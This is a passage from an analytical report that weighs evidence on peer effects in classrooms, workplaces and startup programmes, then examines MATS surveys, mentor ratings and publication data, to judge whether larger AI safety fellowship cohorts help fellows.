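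Two decades later, in *Maimonides' Rule Redux*, Angrist, Lavy and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with 240,310 fifth graders tested between 2002 and 2011, and this time found no effect of class size. The estimates were precise, so the null result isn't just due to a lack of data. They also found that suspiciously many schools had just enough pupils to qualify for an extra class, because the ministry funded schools by number of classes. To correct for this, they used children's birthdays to work out how many pupils each school should have had, and still found no effect.

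Angrist and colleagues think Israeli schooling probably changed after 1991. But they concede that the original evidence looks weaker in hindsight, given the result for third graders and a newer calculation that widens the margins of error. They say research from other countries points to modest benefits from smaller classes, mostly below their first estimate for Israel. Some of those benefits may not be real either. In southern Italy, the apparent gains probably arose because teachers in small classes manipulated more of the test scores.

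The Israeli comparison varies class size but leaves cohort size almost unchanged. A year group of 41 is split into two classes, so a child in it has about half as many classmates as a child in a year group of 40, but almost the same number of peers in the year group. A fellowship that doubles its intake and its mentors together does the reverse, because the cohort grows while each mentor's group stays the same size. Even if small classes had proved very valuable, that would not be an argument against this kind of growth.

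### Lecture classes of 130

The strongest causal evidence on large groups comes from Bocconi University in Milan, which randomly assigned students in its biggest degree programmes to lecture classes. The classes averaged 131 people, close to the size of the largest fellowship cohorts. Students took nearly all of that year's compulsory courses with the same class, and the university reshuffled them the following year. Class sizes varied mainly because lecture rooms differed in size.

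De Giorgi and colleagues found that 20 more students in a class lowered the average grade by about a third of a point on a 30-point scale, an effect they report as both 0.10 and 0.14 SD. Grades fell most for men and for students from poorer families, and about equally for students of high and low ability. Graduates who had been in larger classes also earned less in their first jobs, by an estimated 80 euros a month, or 6%, for 20 more students, though this estimate is less precise than the one for grades. Grades explained only about a tenth of the difference in pay, so larger classes seem to have affected these students mostly in ways that exam results didn't measure.

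De Giorgi and colleagues think disruption is a likelier reason than reduced individual attention for 151 students to learn less than 131. A lecturer can't give much individual attention to either group, as an hour divided equally comes to 27 seconds per student in the smaller group and 24 in the larger. If each student disturbs the lecture 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the room is quiet for 0.999¹³¹, or 88%, of the lecture with 131 students, and for 86% with 151. Each additional student slightly reduces the quiet time for everyone, however many are already there. But larger classes also sat in larger rooms. De Giorgi and colleagues show that the equipment and furniture were much the same, but students at the back were presumably further from the lecturer, which may have caused some of the harm.

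Bandiera, Larcinese and Rasul (2010), in *Heterogeneous class size effects*, found a similar average effect with a different method. They compared the same students and the same teachers across classes at a British university that ranged from fewer than 10 people to more than 200, so differences between individuals couldn't explain the result. At the average class size, the effect on test scores was about −0.11 SD. Increases in class size lowered scores only among the smallest and the largest classes, and had no effect across a range in the middle. At Bocconi, by contrast, a straight line fitted the data well, but the classes there were all fairly large. Classes for management students, the biggest group, ran from 113 to 147. In the British study, unlike at Bocconi, the best students were the most sensitive to class size.

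Neither study found any range of class sizes in which adding students improved results. Any benefit extra classmates bring to coursework is too small to make up for the drawbacks of sharing a teacher and a room.

### Why social lives respond more than grades

Roommates had a clearer influence on what Dartmouth students did outside class. About half of the students eventually joined a fraternity, a sorority or a similar house. Students whose first-year roommate joined were 8 percentage points more likely to join themselves. When both students in a double room joined, they chose the same house 27% of the time. Sacerdote calculated that this would happen 5% of the time if they chose independently. Students couldn't join until their second year, when most no longer lived with their first-year roommates.

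The influence also extended beyond roommates. Students were more likely to join a fraternity or sorority when more people in their dormitory joined, and when more of them had drunk beer in high school. The beer result is more convincing because the drinking happened before these students met. By contrast, Sacerdote found no relationship between a student's grades and those of a randomly chosen person on the same floor.

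One plausible reason for the difference is that friends are part of what makes joining worthwhile. A house is more attractive if your roommate will be there, whereas your roommate's success in chemistry doesn't make your own exam any easier. Joining is also a yes-or-no decision, so a slight influence can settle it for an undecided student. The same influence hardly changes a student's average grade, which depends largely on what they could already do on arrival.

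Sacerdote's data don't support the idea that peers also shape careers. Roommates had no detectable influence on each other's main subject, which he considered a key way they might affect later earnings. In double rooms, both students chose a humanities subject 13% of the time, compared with the 12% expected by chance. Roommates also didn't influence whether the other played on a university sports team. Peers seem to have affected which group people joined far more than what kind of work they prepared for.

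Fellows have already chosen their field when they arrive. They still have to decide whether to stay in AI safety, which organisation to join and whether to start one with somebody they met, and these decisions may have more in common with choosing a house. The benefit that Bostwick and Weinberg found for women in doctoral cohorts was also mainly about staying. This evidence is suggestive at best, and neither study shows that a larger group would have more influence.

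Social benefits can also make a group feel more useful than it is. At Maastricht, Feld and Zölitz compared grades with students' answers to course questionnaires. Students with more able classmates said their group worked better together, but not that it helped them understand the material better. They didn't study longer or rate their tutors more highly. The bottom third also gave higher ratings when more of the group were high achievers, even though their grades appeared to suffer. Only 38% of students started the questionnaire, so these results are tentative. They are still a reason for caution when former fellows praise their cohort, because people can enjoy a group that doesn't improve their work.

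### What carries over to fellows

In a class such as a Maastricht tutorial, students all work on the same material, so almost any competent classmate can help with a problem. The best case for a larger fellowship depends on a fellow finding the one person in fifty who shares her interest. Classroom studies can't test that case, so their failure to find a benefit from more classmates shouldn't count heavily against it.

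Grades also leave out joint work, often by design. Feld and Zölitz excluded 36 courses in which group assignments might have counted towards the grade, since one student's mark would then mechanically depend on another's. That was right for their purpose, but it means their 1.26% figure doesn't include what students produced together. Two fellows can divide a project between them, combine skills that neither has alone and publish the result. A good project can also be worth many times an ordinary one, whereas grades at Maastricht are capped at ten.

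The studies are more informative about help with ordinary skills. A fellow who needs to learn a statistical method or a programming library is much like a student, and may have a neighbour who already knows it. Evidence from random assignment suggests that replacing this neighbour with a more brilliant one would usually make little difference. Fellows are highly selected, but so are Dartmouth students, and Sacerdote thought that similarity between students could make peer effects larger or smaller.

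Only some of the drawbacks of large classes apply to large fellowships. One person who talks during a lecture distracts 130 others, but a fellow who takes a call at her desk disturbs perhaps ten. Mentoring happens in small groups or one to one, so fellows lose a mentor's attention only if the programme admits people faster than it recruits mentors. But in seminars and workshops, the whole cohort may share one speaker and one room. If a programme doubles from 60 fellows to 120, the results from Bocconi are a reason to run each workshop twice instead of booking a larger hall.

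## What do workplaces and startup programmes show?

Workers in many jobs find it harder than students to do well while ignoring their peers, because colleagues share the work or notice when someone slows down. Economists have measured how workers affect one another in supermarkets, on farms and in golf tournaments. They have also studied programmes that bring founders or managers of young firms together for weeks or months. These programmes resemble a fellowship more closely than a classroom does.

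### Cashiers who can be seen

In *Peers at Work* (2006), Mas and Moretti used two years of scanner records from an American supermarket chain to measure how many items each cashier scanned per second. The data covered 394 cashiers in six stores, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009). Shifts overlapped only partly, so a cashier's colleagues changed during the day. Mas and Moretti compared each cashier's speed from one ten-minute period to the next as colleagues came and went.

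Mas and Moretti found that cashiers at a retail chain worked 1.7% faster when the average usual speed of the colleagues on duty rose by 10%. The chain fixed shifts two weeks ahead, and fast cashiers were no more likely to arrive just before a rush, so changes in customer numbers probably don't explain the result. Slow cashiers sped up most, and fast ones rarely slowed down when working beside them. Mas and Moretti calculated that the chain could save about 124,000 hours of work a year by mixing fast and slow cashiers on every shift.

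In the published version of their study, Mas and Moretti report that cashiers' effort depended on the productivity of colleagues who could see them, but not on that of colleagues who couldn't. Cashiers also responded more to colleagues they often worked with. This points to social pressure. Customers join the shortest queue, so a slow cashier leaves more of them to her colleagues, who may resent it. If cashiers had instead been copying a better technique, those who could see a fast colleague should have improved even when she couldn't see them.

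### Golfers, fruit pickers and the average workplace

Professional golfers have little reason to put pressure on a slacking partner, since his bad round improves their own chances. They could still learn from him by watching how his ball drifts in the wind before they choose a club, or how his putt rolls across a slope. But Guryan and colleagues found that the ability of randomly assigned partners made no difference to a player's score. Their published article rules out an effect above 0.043 strokes for each stroke by which the partners are better. At that upper limit, a player would need partners 23 strokes better to improve by one. Caeyers and Fafchamps later found a positive effect, but it was for partners' current scores, not their ability.

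Guryan and colleagues suggest three reasons why golfers differ from cashiers. Golfers may already have been trying as hard as they could, since 93 of them earned more than a million dollars in prize money in 2006. People who are easily affected by others may never reach the top of the sport. Golfers may also learn with experience to ignore the people around them. Fellows resemble golfers in the first two respects, because most want a job in the field afterwards and they have come through a demanding selection, but they have had much less time to learn to ignore their peers.

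Peers can also slow people down. Guryan and colleagues describe a study of fruit pickers by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, in which workers responded to the skill of their friends but showed no sign of responding to anyone else's. Pickers sped up beside a faster friend and slowed down beside a slower one, even though slowing down reduced their pay.

*Peers at work* (van Veldhuizen, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans, 2018) reports that, of 34 studies in a 2015 synthesis of laboratory and field research, 17 found significantly positive peer effects, 16 found no significant effect and one found a negative effect. On average, a worker produced about 1.2% more when co-workers were 10% more productive, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6% to 1.8%. But the effect varied so much between workplaces that the average is a poor predictor for any one of them. The effect tended to be larger where pay depended partly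 on the group's output, and smaller where workers competed or could easily do one another's jobs.

Fellows who work on individual projects aren't paid for group output, and they may later apply for the same jobs. Fellows who share a project, as at LASR Labs, have a stronger reason to care how hard the others work. In either case, the 1.2% figure is for working with more productive colleagues, so we can't use it to predict the effect of doubling a cohort without changing its average ability.

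### Watching and learning

Peer pressure and peer learning are different mechanisms, and a fellowship could have one without the other. Peer pressure requires somebody who can see how hard a person is working and who minds if she slows down, while peer learning only requires somebody who knows something she doesn't.

Van Veldhuizen and colleagues tried to reproduce the cashiers' situation in a laboratory. They put 168 people into teams of four and gave each team a fixed number of addition problems. Everyone received €10 for this stage and could leave once the team had finished, so anyone who slowed down left more work to the others. Some participants could see a teammate's running total, and some knew that a teammate could see theirs. On average, people worked no harder with faster teammates, even when those teammates could see their totals. Some sped up in response to a fast teammate, while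 others slowed down. Sessions lasted at most an hour and a half, so teammates had little time to become familiar with each other, which seems to have mattered among cashiers.

Being watched may worsen performance on difficult work. Guryan and colleagues describe a 1924 experiment in which people in a group wrote more refutations of an argument than people working alone, but the refutations were worse. The psychologist Robert Zajonc later proposed that the presence of others improves performance on well-practised tasks and worsens it on complex ones. Scanning groceries is a well-practised task, but most of what a fellow does in three months is new to her.

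Seeing other people's work can affect how much someone produces, even if they never have any contact. Horton (2010), in *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity*, hired people online to write descriptive labels for photographs. Each person labelled one photograph, judged somebody else's labels, and then labelled another photograph. Those who had judged a long list wrote more labels the second time than those who had judged a short one. In another experiment, Horton told workers to write exactly two labels. Some of those who then saw a list of 11 labels went on to write more than two.

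Horton's explanation is that workers were unsure how much the employer wanted and used one another's output as a clue. *The Causes of Peer Effects in Production*, a later paper on these experiments, reports that work samples from the employer influenced output much as peers' work did. This weakens one argument for a large cohort, that its best projects set a higher standard for everyone. If fellows learn what good research looks like from finished examples, a programme can show them the best projects from earlier years without admitting more fellows.

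For skills that take longer to explain, peers' experience may matter. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work* examines a Japanese company whose staff all work remotely, measuring output by the number of clients each person handled. The estimated benefit from experienced teammates was 0.26 for the quarter of staff who had joined most recently, 0.09 for the next quarter and close to zero for everyone else. Each estimate rests on fewer than 200 observations, so the exact sizes are unreliable. The pattern still suggests that newcomers benefit from having experienced people around them, but nearly everyone in a fellowship cohort is a newcomer, and the experienced people are mostly mentors and research managers.

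Fellows probably learn from their peers more than they feel pressured by them. Peers can't tell how a fellow's work is going by glancing at her screen, and they don't have to finish her experiments if she falls behind. Progress meetings could add some pressure, but they need only a handful of people. A larger cohort is more likely to help through learning, since each extra person may know something that nobody else does.

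### Ten managers who met once a month

The best experiment on learning among peers in a programme comes from Nanchang, China. For *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) worked with the city government to invite young firms to join business associations. They chose 2,820 of the interested firms, with an average of 36 employees each. They randomly assigned 1,500 to groups of about ten and told the other 1,320 there was no room.

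The managers in each group met monthly for a year. They typically toured one member's firm, then spent hours discussing matters such as borrowing, hiring and finding clients. Attendance averaged 87%.

| Outcome | During the year of meetings | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, compared with firms without meetings | +8.1% (0.7% to 16.0%) | +10.3% (0.2% to 21.4%) |
| Management score | +0.21 SD | +0.22 SD |

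The brackets give 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors. The intervals are wide, but other results also suggest that the meetings helped. Firms in the meeting groups gained employees, clients and suppliers, and a separate survey of their workers confirmed that management had improved. The sales figures that managers reported matched their firms' books equally well whether or not they were in a meeting group, so managers hadn't simply exaggerated their sales to please the researchers. Cai and Szeidl estimate that the extra profit was about twice the cost of organising and attending the meetings.

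Peer quality mattered as well. Cai and Szeidl measured it by how many people the other firms in a group employed before the meetings began. Firms whose peers happened to be 10% larger had about 1% higher sales. Chance differences in peers' size were typically much bigger than 10%, so firms whose peers were one standard deviation larger had about 5% higher sales. Size is probably a proxy for other things, such as better managers or more useful contacts.

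Cai and Szeidl tested whether managers learned from one another by telling randomly chosen managers about a government grant for firms and a savings product for individuals. In some groups they told nobody, and in others they told half or 80% of the members. Managers who hadn't been told were about 30 percentage points more likely to apply if others in their group had been. News of the grant spread less in groups where more of the firms competed with one another, but competition made no difference for the savings product. Fellows competing for the same job or to publish first on the same question may have a similar reason to keep quiet, and that becomes more likely as a programme adds people to a topic.

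Cai and Szeidl also arranged for 466 of these managers to meet once with about nine people from other groups. By the end of the year, managers had formed business partnerships with 1.2 more people in their regular group than in the one-off group, and received referrals from 2.2 more. They also showed more trust in their regular partners. The regular groups were similar in size but spent far more time together, so the comparison doesn't show whether twelve meetings with the same nine people are better than twelve meetings with different ones.

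Some of these gains wouldn't carry over to research. A manager can sell to another member of the group, and the owner of a small firm may have had no peers to talk to before the meetings, whereas fellows already have mentors and an office full of colleagues. The programme also had 145 separate groups of ten, and nearly all of the contact took place within them, so a manager would have had much the same experience if there had been only 15 groups.

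### Founders who talk each other out of it

Good advice doesn't always lead to more activity. DBusiness' *The Good and the Bad of Flocking Together* describes how Harvard Business School divides its first-year students into sections of about 90, who take all their courses together for nine months. Students don't choose their section, so some have many classmates who have already founded a firm and others have few.

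Lerner and Malmendier (2013), in *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, found that students were less likely to become entrepreneurs when a higher share of their classmates had been entrepreneurs before business school. In the working paper, the whole decline was in ventures that failed, and the estimated effect on successful ventures was positive but not statistically significant.

Lerner and Malmendier think students learned from one another which business plans were worth pursuing. For example, someone who has run a restaurant can tell a classmate why the one he is planning will lose money. Experienced founders might instead have discouraged classmates from starting any business, by describing the long hours, but then the number of successful ventures should have fallen too. Successful ventures are rare, however, so the data may not be precise enough to rule out a small decline.

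A fellowship could easily overlook this kind of benefit. If a fellow's neighbour persuades her in week two to drop an experiment that couldn't have worked, she may finish one project instead of two, which would look like a loss in a count of papers or new organisations.

Peers may also influence whether people want to be founders. Becker, Ebbers and Engel (2023) surveyed participants four times during a five-month accelerator, a programme that trains and supports a cohort of startups. Connected participants had similar levels of passion for founding companies. Becker and colleagues attribute 57% of this similarity to influence and 34% to participants having sought out people like themselves. Influence was stronger within startup teams than between them, and the researchers found no such effects for passion for inventing. The split between influence and choice depends on a statistical model,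 since participants chose their own contacts. The findings fit the results from Dartmouth, where roommates affected which groups students joined much more than how well they studied.

### Neighbours, old friends and a shared office

Startup programmes often seat strangers next to each other in the hope that they will talk. *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance* (Hasan and Koning, 2019) tested whether teams at a bootcamp for new entrepreneurs in India benefited from working near teams that performed well. For teams whose members knew nobody else there, a one-SD improvement in nearby teams' performance was associated with a two-thirds-SD improvement in the quality of their own prototype. Teams with many existing ties to other participants interacted less with their neighbours, which limited the effect.

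An effect of two-thirds of an SD is about 50 times that of better classmates at Maastricht, so it should be interpreted cautiously. Teams were designing something new, and a neighbour's suggestion can help more with that than with an exam. But shared conditions could also have made neighbouring teams' results more alike.

The result for teams with existing ties is also relevant to cohort size. Their members had more people to talk to than the newcomers did, so they talked less to the people beside them. If fellows behave the same way, they will spend some time with added peers that they would otherwise have spent with existing ones. Newcomers to AI safety who arrive knowing nobody could gain the most from good neighbours.

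Start-Up Chile, a public accelerator, gave young firms cash and office space shared with other founders, and gave some of them structured schooling as well. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) compared applicants just above the cutoffs for these benefits with those just below. It found no evidence that cash and shared office space alone improved a firm's performance, but firms that also received the schooling did significantly better.

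If working among other founders were very valuable alone, the basic package should have shown some benefit. There could still be a small benefit that the study didn't detect, and the schooling may have worked partly by getting founders to talk to each other. But a programme that grew slightly would add firms like those near the cutoff, and for them the Chilean evidence favours spending on teaching over more desks.

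### From no peers to a few, and from a few to many

None of these startup programmes tested the effect of cohort size. The Nanchang groups all had about ten members, the Harvard sections had about 90, and Hasan and Koning examined how well neighbouring teams performed. Four of the workplace and business studies did change the number of people someone worked with.

Van Veldhuizen and colleagues describe the smallest experiment, by Falk and Ichino, in which 24 high-school students spent four hours preparing a mailing. Eight worked alone and 16 worked in pairs, with each pair sharing a room. In their own experiment, van Veldhuizen and colleagues also had 20 people do the addition problems alone, for comparison with the teams of four.

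| Study | Change in the number of peers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falk and Ichino | From none to one | Students in pairs produced more |
| van Veldhuizen and colleagues | From none to three | No significant difference (6.85 problems a minute alone, 6.61 in teams) |
| Cai and Szeidl | From none to about nine | Sales rose by 8.1% |
| Mas and Moretti | One more cashier on a shift | Cashiers she could see sped up, and the others slowed down |

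The first three studies compare having a few peers with having none. Fellows who share an office already have a few peers, even in a cohort of 20. Only the cashier study measures the effect of adding one person to an existing group, and the result depended on where people stood. An extra cashier serves some of the customers, so the others have less need to hurry unless she is watching them. Fellows don't share a queue, so a new fellow gives the others no such reason to slow down. But she can watch or help only the people near her, and she may take some of a mentor's time from people she never meets.

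The Harvard result could support larger cohorts only if students' decisions improve with the number of experienced founders in their section, rather than the share. Lerner and Malmendier measured the share, but the sections were about the same size, so a higher share also meant a higher number, and the result doesn't show which one matters. Doubling a section would raise only the number. If 5% of students have founded a firm, a section of 90 has four or five founders and a section of 180 has nine.

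The rate of failed ventures varied much more among sections with few experienced founders, which suggests that the first few founders matter most. We would expect this if a section with only one or two depends on whether they are good critics and willing to speak up, while in a section with eight or nine, somebody will probably point out the flaw in a bad plan. A fellowship of 60 in which 5% of fellows have led a research project has three such people. It could get three more by doubling its intake, or by asking three outside researchers to spend an afternoon reading proposals.

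## What do safety fellowships' own records show?

None of the studies discussed so far looked at AI safety fellows. MATS has surveyed its fellows at the end of several cohorts and again months or years later, and has collected mentors' ratings of them. Fellows clearly value their peers, but the records contain very little evidence on whether fellows would gain from having more peers.

### The 2024 alumni survey

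In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two of them (46%) responded. Of these respondents, 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Through the programme, 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about.

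Counting the alumni who didn't answer, the true share could be anywhere from 38%, if none of them valued their peers this highly, to 92%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who enjoyed a programme are probably more willing to fill in its survey. The ten-point lead of peers over mentorship amounts to only about seven people.

Some of the 63% who met a collaborator may have met them outside their cohort. MATS also introduced fellows to researchers who worked nearby, and the figure doesn't separate the two groups. Alumni may not be able to separate them either. One said the main benefit was a better picture of the field, picked up from seminars, peers, mentors and parties, and called this "an osmosis process and hard to attribute to specific people".

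### Peers or mentors?

When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 cohort at the end of the programme, 38% of the 61 respondents (about 23 people) said mentorship was the most valuable element. Half of the rest named the cohort. This is about 19 people if "the rest" includes the 15 respondents who didn't call any element the most valuable, and about 12 if it doesn't.

MATS counted different things in the two surveys, which can explain why the results seem to conflict. Suppose that four out of ten fellows consider their mentor the most valuable part of the programme, three find theirs significantly helpful and three get little from theirs. Two of the ten consider their peers the most valuable part, six find them significantly helpful and two don't. Mentors then rank higher by four to two if we count only the top rating, but peers rank higher by eight to seven if we count the top two.

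Fellows' comments suggest that mentoring did vary this much. Some fellows in the winter cohort said their mentors had transformed their research, while another had a weekly call of 20 to 30 minutes towards the end. According to the alumni survey, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

This shortage may partly explain why alumni rated peers highly. One winter fellow, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, got enough guidance from a research manager, another fellow and conversations with the rest of the cohort. The full-scale cohorts in the alumni survey had roughly three times as many fellows per mentor as MATS planned for summer 2026. If peers partly make up for limited mentoring, they may matter less to fellows now than they did to the alumni surveyed in 2024.

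Newcomers seem to rely on the cohort more than people who already know the field. In their retrospective on the summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that 61% of fellows attributed at least half of the programme's value to their mentor. Fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer at an AI safety organisation were more likely to say this. Rocket and colleagues infer that people with existing connections gained less from their peers and the Berkeley research community. Hasan and Koning similarly found that, among Indian entrepreneurs, neighbours mattered most to teams that knew nobody else.

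One fellow that summer made the much bolder claim that talking about research all day had improved the process of refining research ideas "perhaps by a factor of 3", because fellows got quick warnings about approaches that wouldn't work. This is one person's guess, but it describes a plausible way for peers to help. The cohort had 60 fellows, 50 of whom attended in person.

### Why a high rating for peers doesn't mean that more would be better

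Fellows' ratings of their peers cover only the peers they had. An organiser deciding whether to double a cohort needs to know what the additional fellows would contribute, which these ratings don't measure.

When fellows call their peers a significant part of a programme's value, their answers don't show whether they would benefit from a larger cohort. Suppose that three fellows each gain 86 units of value from 60 peers, and the number of peers doubles to 120. The first fellow's gain would rise only to 92, because each additional peer adds less. The second's would double to 172, because every peer adds the same amount. The third's would fall to 70, because the larger group is distracting. Before the change, all three could truthfully have called their peers a significant part of the programme's value.

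Many fellows probably also compare their cohort with having no research peers. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have done without the programme, the most common answer (24%) was independent safety research without a mentor. Even a few good colleagues are a large improvement for someone who would have worked alone.

The same reasoning applies to the rest of the programme. One former fellow was delighted to have spent two months without having to think about food, but that doesn't show that the programme should serve more meals.

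The alumni survey also covers only four early cohorts, and the three full-scale ones had 31, 58 and 60 fellows. At most, the 82% figure suggests that fellows can value their peers very highly in a cohort half the size of the 2026 one. Comparing ratings from the cohorts of 31 and 60 might tell us more, but MATS published only a combined figure for all four cohorts.

The best support for larger cohorts in this survey is that 46% of respondents said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators. But they were describing their needs when surveyed, in some cases two years after leaving, and more introductions might have helped them as much as a larger cohort. In a retrospective on its April–July 2024 extension phase, MATS describes fellows who were building on a former fellow's research without knowing about that person, because nobody had introduced them.

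### Contacts made in two cohorts

Comparing how many useful contacts fellows made in cohorts of different sizes would come closest to direct evidence on the effect of cohort size. MATS has published comparable figures for summer 2023 and winter 2023–24. At the start and end of each programme, fellows reported how many people in the field they would feel comfortable asking for professional advice, and how many they could approach about collaborating on research. MATS counted the increases as new contacts.

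| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 60 | 63 |
| Attended in person for at least part of the time | 50 | 58 |
| Length of main research phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| New professional connections (median) | 4.5 | 5 |
| New potential collaborators | 5 or 6 | 5 |
| Likelihood of recommending MATS, out of 10 (average) | 8.9 | 9.2 |

(For summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues give an average of 5 potential collaborators in their summary and 6.0 in their main text. MATS later gave the median as 6.)

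The two cohorts are too similar in size for this comparison to be much use. Even if contacts grew in proportion to the cohort, three extra fellows would add only about a quarter of a potential collaborator per person. The answers from summer 2023 had a standard deviation of 6.8, so the averages of two such cohorts could easily differ by two through chance. One fellow reported 30 professional contacts at the start and 20 at the end.

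Fellows had about 60 peers and gained five or six potential collaborators, some of whom may not have been peers. So at most about one in ten of a fellow's peers became a potential collaborator.

If the other nine had nothing to offer, suitable partners are scarce, and a cohort of 120 should give each fellow ten or twelve of them. If fellows ran out of time to get to know the other nine, a cohort of 120 would still give each fellow five or six. The published figures fit both explanations.

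A few remarks suggest that time, rather than the size of the cohort (about 60), limited how many peers fellows met. Some fellows in summer 2023 wanted more socialising with their cohort than they got, and MATS responded by planning social events earlier in the programme. The following winter, MATS put fellows into random groups to discuss AI safety strategy, and one said they had met more people as a result.

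Sara Price, a fellow in the 2024 extension, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS, partly because it let her "collaborate more broadly with people in other streams" (the groups around other mentors). The extension had 36 fellows, up from 26 the previous time, split between London, Berkeley and remote work. Price had fewer peers around her than in the main programme, but more time and fewer scheduled events. MATS's retrospective doesn't report how many contacts fellows made during the extension.

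### Too many fellows per host

The winter retrospective includes one complaint directly about the number of fellows. MATS took fellows to a lunch at FAR Labs and a dinner at Constellation, two Berkeley offices where AI safety researchers work. Some fellows were dissatisfied with the lunch and, to a lesser extent, the dinner. MATS concluded that there had been too many fellows for each person from the host office.

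The dinner had scored about one point lower in summer 2023, when MATS held it at its own office. MATS thinks moving it to Constellation improved the ratio of fellows to hosts, although visitors from two other programmes there may also have made the evening better. If 20 researchers come to dinner, 60 fellows can talk to them in groups of three, but 120 fellows would need groups of six.

Fellows' highest-rated networking event was a conference, EA Global: Bay Area, so they didn't object to crowds in general. At the lunch, they seem to have been bothered by having to share a few experienced people with so many other fellows. Enlarging the cohort makes this worse unless the number of hosts grows too.

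### Steady ratings from mentors

Mentors' ratings of fellows come closer to measuring performance than fellows' opinions of one another do. MATS (2026), an analysis of selection data from May 2026, reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four successive cohorts.

The analysis is unsigned, and its text doesn't always match its tables, which are probably more reliable. For MATS's 2025 alumni survey, the text ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills as the main ways the programme helped. The table puts skills first, with 32 respondents naming research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Similarly, the text of MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from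 44% to 35%.

The next table combines the ratings in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* with cohort sizes MATS has given elsewhere. The last column merges the analysis's separate figures for fellows who did and didn't go on to an extension.

| Cohort | Fellows | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher | Share with a publication by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | no figure | no figure | 65% |
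| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 7.20 | 22% | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 | 7.34 | 33% | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 7.16 | 25% | 59% |
| Winter 2025–26 | no figure | 7.52 | 40% | 14% |

MATS suggests in its analysis that keeping ratings steady while cohorts grew is a kind of improvement. But the rated cohorts whose sizes we know differed by fewer than 20 people, and the larger increases came before and after them. The summer 2026 cohort of 120 had just started when MATS produced the analysis, so it had no ratings yet.

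In summer 2023, mentors of a cohort of 60 fellows gave average ratings of 7.0 for technical skill, 6.7 for knowledge of the field, 7.1 for research judgement and 8.9 for motivation, for an overall average of 7.4. Ratings were about the same in the later cohort of 98, but the comparison is rough because the questions weren't identical and most of the mentors had probably changed.

Steady ratings still wouldn't show that cohort size makes no difference, because several things can move the average at once:

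change in average rating = (change in fellows' ability on arrival) + (change in help from peers) + (change in supervision) − (rise in mentors' standards)

The invented figures below show four ways to arrive at the same result.

| What happened as the cohort grew | Ability | Peers | Supervision | Standards | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peers helped more, but the added fellows were weaker | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
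| Crowding did harm, but fellows got more supervision | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Peers helped more, and mentors came to expect more | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |

At least two of these things changed at MATS. The number of fellows per mentor kept falling. The number of applicants roughly doubled between winter 2024–25 and summer 2026, which may have let MATS fill extra places without accepting weaker candidates. Adjusting for fellows' ability would be difficult, because the information in their applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

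The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors scored each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one underlying factor accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in these scores, and attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. A fellow whose peers taught her a great deal about the field but didn't improve her experiments might therefore get much the same ratings as she would have without them. Most mentors also supervise only a few fellows, so they can't easily judge whether a whole cohort is better than the last one.

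### Publications per fellow

The publication figures are more useful because the case for larger cohorts depends on output per person. In the winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows, 65% of those in the data had at least one publication by May 2026. In the next cohort, which had about 90 fellows, the figure was 76%, even though they had less time to publish.

The larger cohort's publication rate was 11 percentage points higher, which is mildly encouraging for larger cohorts. But with only 51 people in the smaller cohort and 75 in the larger one, the difference could be due to chance. The larger cohort also had about twice as many mentors, which may have made more difference than the extra peers. The analysis counts returning fellows only in their latest cohort, so the earlier cohorts may be missing some of their strongest or most persistent people. Still, there is no sign that fellows became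 less likely to publish when the cohort grew by almost half.

Members of the last two cohorts had much less time to publish, so their lower shares don't show that growth did harm. By May 2026, fellows from the most recent cohort had had about six months, compared with about two years for those from summer 2024. Also, if the data include blog posts and workshop papers, a fellow with one of these counts the same as a fellow with five influential papers, so the share of fellows with any publication could miss a large change in quality.

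### No programme has published a comparison group

Other fellowships have published even less than MATS. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits 17 programmes, including MATS and LASR Labs. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, used AI to find the programmes' published claims and then checked every figure herself.

| What programmes had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
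|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method alongside the main result | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Thomas-Walters found this figure only in recruitment posts, with no report to explain it. She considers MATS one of the most transparent programmes, but criticises it for combining "possibly" and "probably" when it reports that 78% of alumni thought their publication might not have happened without MATS.

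She also points out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have gone into safety research anyway, so their later careers may show how well MATS selects people more than how much it helps them. The argument is reasonable, but willingness to work unpaid doesn't show that someone would have succeeded alone. Fellows might forgo a stipend because they expect to gain so much from the mentors and the cohort.

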